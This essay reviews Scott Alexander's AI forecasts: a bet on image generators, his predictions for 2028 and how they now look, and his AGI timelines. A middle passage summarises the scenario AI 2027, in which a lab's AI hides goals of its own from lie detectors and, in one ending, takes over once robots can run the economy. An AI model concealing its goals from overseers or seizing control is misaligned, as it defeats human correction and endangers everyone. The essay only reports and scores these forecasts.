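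Marcus also suspected data contamination. OpenAI could have trained its model on the published prompts, or hired people to make pictures of them for training, and the model could then have succeeded on those prompts without any general ability. The available evidence suggests that this wasn't the main explanation. GPT-4o correctly drew a scene that Marcus had made up, in which a scientist at a nightclub balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee. Readers of Alexander's blog invented other scenes, including a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit in eyeshadow, and got convincing results. But a few successes chosen by readers don't replace a proper test. One reader suggested a good design for next time, in which the parties would agree on ten prompts, publish five, and have the judge keep the rest secret until the deadline.

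After losing, Vitor wrote under Alexander's post that he had been too pessimistic, "but not by a lot", that the prompts had been a bit too easy, and that he would have won with a two-year deadline. He also denied ever agreeing that robots could replace humans in the pictures, and he still thought that AI struggled to follow several instructions at once. But his original claim had been that truly solving the problem was as hard as building a generally intelligent machine. That was wrong for prompts as complex as these five, since GPT-4o drew them all and nobody in the argument considered it generally intelligent.

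### The harder fox

Alexander himself reported a prompt that GPT-4o could not get quite right. He asked for a fox wearing lipstick and reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet, with a red basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder holding a key in its mouth. He compared GPT-4o to a person who hears a long request once and tries to hold it all in working memory. He expected the problem to go away when AI could plan, draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt and then continue. He admitted that he could not prove this, and that the program has access to the prompt the whole time.

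The explanation has two weaknesses. Longer prompts would fail more often even without a memory limit, because they offer more chances for error. GPT-4o also failed at some very short requests. Several readers could not get it to draw a clock showing anything but about ten past ten, the time on most clocks in advertisements. When one of them insisted on ten to five, it changed the numerals and left the hands where they were. Drawing a clock doesn't take much working memory, so the program seems to have reproduced the images most common in its training data, as DALL-E 2 did when it put lipstick on the astronaut.

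Alexander's remedy also partly supports Marcus's view. Alexander thought the ability to plan and check might emerge from training, or that engineers might have to add it by hand, in which case size alone would not have been enough.

Marcus ended his 2025 essay by predicting that people would still easily find such counterexamples at the end of 2027, because he thinks the limits are built into language models. He offered to bet on it. In 2023, Alexander had given a 30% chance that Marcus would still be able to find ridiculous errors in 2028. Marcus's prediction has a year left, and no one can score it without firmer terms. He did not say whether it covers only pictures, how long the search may take, or how often the best model must fail. OpenAI has since released newer image generators, so the stage scene from 2025 can't settle the prediction.

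### Bigger or built differently

The winning model, GPT-4o, had a different design from the losing one, DALL-E 2, which weakens the bet as evidence for the scaling hypothesis. DALL-E 2 is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. OpenAI built GPT-4o's image generator into the language model itself, and it produces a picture piece by piece, much as it produces text. OpenAI trained DALL-E 3, which came between the two, on longer and more accurate captions, but it still failed Chen's test. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale.

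The result therefore gives little support to Alexander's June 2022 forecast of a DALL-E-3 that was much bigger but otherwise basically the same. It better supports his original guess that a slightly better language model would solve most of the problems, although the improvement needed was more than slight. When he announced his early victory on Astral Codex Ten in September 2022, he credited "simple scaling and normal progress", but almost any improvement counts as normal progress. The change of design doesn't support Marcus's programme either, because as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, GPT-4o generates images without the explicit symbolic machinery he recommended.

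### How people quote the record

In December 2025, Alexander's September 2022 announcement still had its headline about winning a three-year bet in three months, and no correction, although he had withdrawn the claim within weeks. Readers who follow an old link to it could quote the claim without knowing that he withdrew it. He has corrected other posts in place. Marcus complained in June 2022 that Alexander had accused him of saying that GPT's failures "prove" statistical AI to be a dead end, and the sentence now reads "provide evidence".

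Most of those who discussed the bet at the time also acknowledged Alexander's retraction. Marcus quoted the headline to attack it, objecting that five prompts with ten tries each were a poor replacement for Winoground, a 1,600-item test of whether a program can distinguish "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" from "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". He later added the retraction to his essay. The Metaculus question also reflected the retraction by requiring Chen's approval. Pablo Stafforini, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, later listed Astral Codex Ten's 2025 post on the final result in his online bibliography, with an abstract that mentions the trouble with very complex prompts.

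Alexander's missed forecasts get less attention. In his 2025 post, he repeats his forecast that the problems would go away within "a few months" but does not say whether it came true. He also reports that DALL-E 3 got two of the five prompts right, but does not mention that he had expected it to solve them all. Marcus quoted the DALL-E 3 forecast in June 2022 but did not return to it in 2025, when it would have helped his case.

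In the comment that led to the bet, Vitor also alleged an earlier miss. He wrote that Alexander had "naively" said in 2020 that GPT-like models with 100 trillion parameters would exist by about 2022, and linked to a comment under Slate Star Codex's June 2020 post on GPT-3. Alexander reprinted the accusation in September 2022 and July 2025 without answering it. Neither man quoted the 2020 comment, so whether it was a firm forecast or passing speculation remains unverified. If Vitor's paraphrase is fair, Alexander was far off. Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models of mid-2022, had 540 billion parameters, and 100 trillion is about 185 times that.

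## Forecasts still running: the 2028 list, AI 2027 and dates for AGI

In February 2023, while grading his 2018 list, Alexander published a new set of predictions for 2028. McCluskey again responded with his own numbers, in a Bayesian Investor post that lists both sets together. Alexander will presumably grade the 2028 predictions in February 2028, about fourteen months from now.

| Prediction for 2028 | Alexander | McCluskey | Evidence by December 2026 | Status |
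|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI visibly moves a big economic indicator | 15% | 12% or 20% | Data-centre building has added about 0.3% to US GDP | Open |
| Marcus can find three ordinary situations where the best language models usually err | 30% | 25% | The best models get 96–98% on questions that people find easy | Open |
| AI plays any computer game at human level, with unlimited practice | 25% | 35% | Models went from under 1% to over 70% on unfamiliar games in 2026 | Looks likely |
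| The same, as a newcomer to the game | 10% | 30% | As above, but the games are small puzzles | Open |
| A useful product with a scratchpad or stable memory | 50% | Declined to bet | Companies have sold models that reason in a scratchpad since 2024 | Happened |
| A short cartoon to order | 40% | 75% | Public video generators make them | Happened |
| A film of big-budget quality to order | 2% | 6% | No known example | Open |
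| A publishable philosophy paper | 65% | 70% | Indirect: models prove major theorems | Looks likely |
| A scientific advance as exciting as AI-driven drug design | 30% | 30% | Proofs of famous conjectures | Happened |
| 350,000 Americans with AI romantic companions | 33% | 40% | Companion apps have millions of users worldwide | Looks likely |
| AI a smaller political issue than abortion | 60% | 20% | Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but that does not rank it against abortion | Open |

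Alexander was too cautious about what AI would be able to do. Seven of these predictions are about capabilities: the two on games, the scratchpad, the cartoon, the film, the philosophy paper and the scientific advance. His probabilities for them add up to 2.2, so he expected about two to come true. Three already have, and two more look likely. Where McCluskey gave a probability for a capability, it was higher than Alexander's, except on the scientific advance, where they agreed. On the cartoon, Alexander's squared error is 0.36 and McCluskey's is 0.06.

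The scientific advance is the clearest success. Alexander asked only that it be as exciting as his previous item, a 20% forecast that applications for new drugs would rise notably because AI had become very good at designing them. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. That month Anthropic and OpenAI also released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. An internal OpenAI model then disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar (December 2026) in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. These results easily meet Alexander's standard, though a strict judge could object that mathematics isn't scientific research, or that medicines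 matter more than theorems.

The evidence on games comes mostly from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players must work out the rules of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that people could solve all the games and that leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). The adapted setup might count under Alexander's rules, since he allowed programmers a few days to connect the AI to each game as long as they didn't redesign it.

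These results are most relevant to the newcomer prediction, to which he gave only a 10% chance. But he wrote "a random computer game", which could be a fast shooter or a strategy game that takes sixty hours, and nobody has drawn a random sample of games. McCluskey foresaw this difficulty and gave a 40% chance that the first games prediction would be too hard to resolve, and 45% for the second.

### Where the wording decides

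Alexander's prediction about Marcus requires three "semi-normal" situations in which the most advanced language models make ridiculous errors that a human teenager would not make, more than half the time. He excluded tricks that confuse a model with odd strings of characters. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, based on questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and close variants, the average fell to 86%.

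Marcus could still be right despite those scores, because he needs only three failures. An error rate of 2% to 4% on 544 questions means 11 to 22 wrong answers, which is enough if a model gets the same few wrong every time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the outcome depends largely on whether questions about pictures are a fair test of a "language AI". If they are, Marcus could probably find three failures today. If only text counts, Alexander's 70% confidence in the opposite outcome looks about right. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, shortly before Alexander's prediction falls due.

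The economic prediction is hard to judge because of the words "visible" and "direct". The economist Jason Furman (November 2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. Most of the money goes on imports, and he called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Economists can calculate an effect of that size, but it would not be noticeable on a chart of GDP. It also comes from spending to build AI, which may not be what Alexander meant by a direct effect of AI. McCluskey had already given two probabilities, 12% on a strict reading and 20% if a rise in interest rate futures also counted.

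The wording of some other predictions makes them even harder to judge. McCluskey refused to bet on the scratchpad because Alexander required a product that "fulfills the promise" of the idea. Models that reason at length before answering are clearly useful enough to release, which is the second half of the condition. But in June 2026 Alexander was still wondering whether "hackish scratchpads" could make up for AI's inability to learn continuously, so a strict judge could say that the promise remains unfulfilled. The philosophy paper counts without being accepted "if everyone agrees" that it is good enough, which is a difficult test to meet because philosophers seldom agree unanimously.

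Another item was whether the leading big tech company would be ahead of the leading "AI-only company", and Alexander gave DeepMind as an example of the latter. Google already owned DeepMind and merged it with its other main AI laboratory two months later, so the question no longer has a sensible answer if Google is in front.

The threshold for romantic companions is low, about one American in a thousand, and Alexander said he would accept as evidence either a company's figures or a cultural phenomenon of about the right size. He gave only a 5% chance that as many people would talk every month to an AI *advertised* as a therapist or coach. McCluskey expected millions to use AI for therapy or coaching but put the chance at 6%, because he thought companies would be careful about what they advertised.

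McCluskey and Alexander disagreed most about politics. McCluskey gave a 55% chance that AI would be a bigger issue than abortion, and Alexander gave 20%. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) put the share of US adults with that view at 64%. But people can be uneasy about AI without voting on it, and the prediction could still go either way.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a much more dramatic forecast that Alexander co-wrote. It is a month-by-month story about the next few years of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI the year before, founded the group to write a sequel to his 2021 blog post *What 2026 Looks Like*, which had held up unusually well. Eli Lifland, a champion forecaster, was also a co-author of *AI 2027*.

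In the story, clumsy AI assistants appear in 2025 and get steadily better at programming. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a review of the scenario, gives the later timetable. By January 2027 AI agents can do the engineering work of AI research. By June human researchers no longer contribute, and by September AI does all of the research, about fifty times faster than the pace of 2025. Progress accelerates through a feedback loop, in which AI that writes code well speeds up the research that produces better AI. The speedup is expressed as a multiplier, the number of months of ordinary progress made in one month with AI's help.

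The story splits in the middle of 2027, when the leading company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its AI has goals of its own and is hiding them. The evidence, such as lie detectors that keep going off, is inconclusive. In one ending, the company goes back to an older, weaker model whose reasoning it can read and builds on that instead. This delays it by a few months, but the resulting AI is loyal. In the other ending, the company applies a shallow fix because it is racing China, and the AI takes over once robots can run the economy without people.

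Alexander's part in this was modest, by his own account. In a post carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), he said he had volunteered part-time since October 2024, "doing some writing and publicity work", and could take no credit for the forecast, or even for most of the writing and publicity. Lifland, Larsen and colleagues gave him more credit for the writing, saying that he had volunteered to rewrite their material in an engaging style and that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours".

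On the day of publication, he also told the podcaster Patel, who interviewed him together with Kokotajlo in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, that there was "only like 20% chance" of things going as fast as in the scenario. He said the pace was Kokotajlo's estimate, not his own median, but was plausible enough that people should prepare for it. Even Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 before the team finished writing, and changing a nearly final draft would have been a lot of work. In the LessWrong discussion of *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one participant could name only one person connected with the project who might really expect things to go that fast.

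Citing *AI 2027* as Alexander's prediction of AGI in 2027 is therefore wrong. It turns a 20% chance into a definite prediction and credits him with a date that someone else chose. If events turn out slower than the scenario, a forecast of 20% will have a squared error of 0.04, compared with 1 for a forecast of certainty.

The mistake is easy to make because Alexander was a named author, called himself the scenario's "celebrity spokesperson", and spent much of a long interview defending its timetable as "ours". The scenario's title also includes the year, and his qualification came well over an hour into a podcast. In February 2026 the essayist Freddie deBoer offered him a $5,000 bet that AI would not seriously disrupt the economy within three years. DeBoer called him "a signatory of the AGI 2027 thing" in the passage reproduced in Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the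 Singularity will kick off*.

The LessWrong user zeshen copied out the terms of deBoer's bet in *zeshen's Shortform*. To win, deBoer needs US unemployment to be no higher than 18% on 14 February 2029, and real GDP to be no more than 30% below or 35% above its February 2026 level. He also needs no occupational category in the official statistics to have lost half its jobs, which is risky for him, as zeshen noticed, because some categories are tiny. Apart from that condition, Alexander's published views give him little reason to bet against deBoer, since Alexander expects years to pass between the arrival of a capable AI and any upheaval in employment.

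The scenario's authors regularly compare it with events. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the real pace at roughly 70% to 90% of the fictional one, depending on which measures are included. At 75%, companies would reach an Automated Coder around the middle of 2027. The group defines this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using it. The authors were pleased with their chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", but they had been wrong to expect China to merge its AI projects by the middle of the year, and wrong about how secure American laboratories would be.

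They counted public attention to AI as their biggest error because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase. This gives some support to Alexander's 60% prediction that abortion would remain a bigger issue than AI, although they doubted the survey and thought AI had obviously become more prominent.

### Dates for AGI

Alexander gave his own dates for AGI on 11 June 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gave a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no catastrophe such as a nuclear war and no international pause on AI research. The assumption of no pause is a large one, because he also gave a 40% chance that the United States and China would agree on a well-designed pause before AI became impossible to stop.

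He argued that AI is already clever enough in one sense, since it can answer questions about quantum physics, but that it lacks the ability to stay on course, act on its own and understand its situation. The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a person, and that length has been growing exponentially. If the trend continues, AI will reach human level near the early end of his range.

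AGI could come sooner if AI speeds up AI research. Alexander called this one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, because nobody knows what happens when there is far more research talent than computing power to support it. AGI could come later if progress is harder near the top of the human range, where AI has less to learn from, or if AI needs a kind of continuous learning that it doesn't have. He also expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028. He allows for dates after 2045 mostly because he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything".

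He described his most likely scenario as AGI in 2031, with more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s. This does not fit his percentages very well. He gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving in the eighteen months to the end of 2027 and another 25% over the next seven years, an average of less than 4% a year. Unless he thinks 2031 is much more likely than the years on either side of it, 2027 is the likelier date. The 2031 scenario makes more sense as an example of a middling outcome.

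He also estimated how long various later events would take, counting from the arrival of AGI:

| Event after AGI | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | Not given |
| AI is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI can produce a century of technological progress in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
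| People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

In most of the futures he imagines, AI surpasses human geniuses before ordinary offices finish adopting it. He based his ten-year estimate for adoption on the personal computer, which took about twenty years, and on AI companies' faster revenue growth.

Alexander gave a 20% chance that the first AIs beyond human control will want to wipe out humanity, the same figure he gave Patel for the risk of doom in April 2025. He admitted that a 40% chance of a pause ought to lower his estimate to perhaps 12%. He kept it at 20%, partly because a pause mostly postpones the danger, but conceded that he might be attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

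He also denied having changed his mind since *AI 2027*. The 20% he gave in 2025 supports him, because it fits well with 25% for AGI by 2027. His other evidence is weaker. He quoted an earlier statement that members of the team, himself included, had medians "later in the 2020s or early 2030s". A median of 2034 is at the very end of that range or outside it. He also says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's earlier ones. But Lifland's median for AI that matches the best experts at nearly everything moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in January 2026, before the group's forecasts turned earlier again in the spring. Anyone who deferred to Lifland throughout would have changed their mind at least twice. Alexander's dates have probably moved later by a few years, which falls short of a reversal.

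He does not appear to have revised his numbers since June, although he invited readers to submit their own and promised to think hard about any forecast on which the smart readers all disagreed with him.

One reader proposed a bet. He argued that if there was a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, employment in knowledge work should be collapsing by then, so Alexander should accept a bet that would win him $3,000 if it was and lose him $1,000 if it wasn't. Those odds are fair only if the collapse has a 25% chance. Alexander's figures imply a much lower chance, because jobs disappear only after businesses adopt the technology. He gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 25% chance of adoption within three years after that, which together give about a 6% chance that AI will do half of knowledge work by around 2030. The reader's bet would end three years earlier. In what appears to be his reply,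 Alexander doubted that employment would collapse at all. He said AI was already writing more than 90% of code, and the market for programmers had barely changed.

A bet on AGI itself would be harder still to settle. Readers couldn't agree whether plumbers and psychiatrists do knowledge work, or whether 90% of jobs means 90% of workers or 90% of occupations. One thought that Anthropic's Claude Fable had already met the definition, and another replied that it still got stuck in loops and wrote nonsense. Alexander's wording concerns what AI is intelligent enough to do, so whether people still hold these jobs wouldn't settle the question. DeBoer had avoided the term because, as the economist Kling quotes him in *AI and the Economy*, words like AGI "let people move the goalposts endlessly", while unemployment and GDP are more or less objective. His bet will have a clear answer in February 2029,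 but it won't show whether Alexander's dates for AGI were right.
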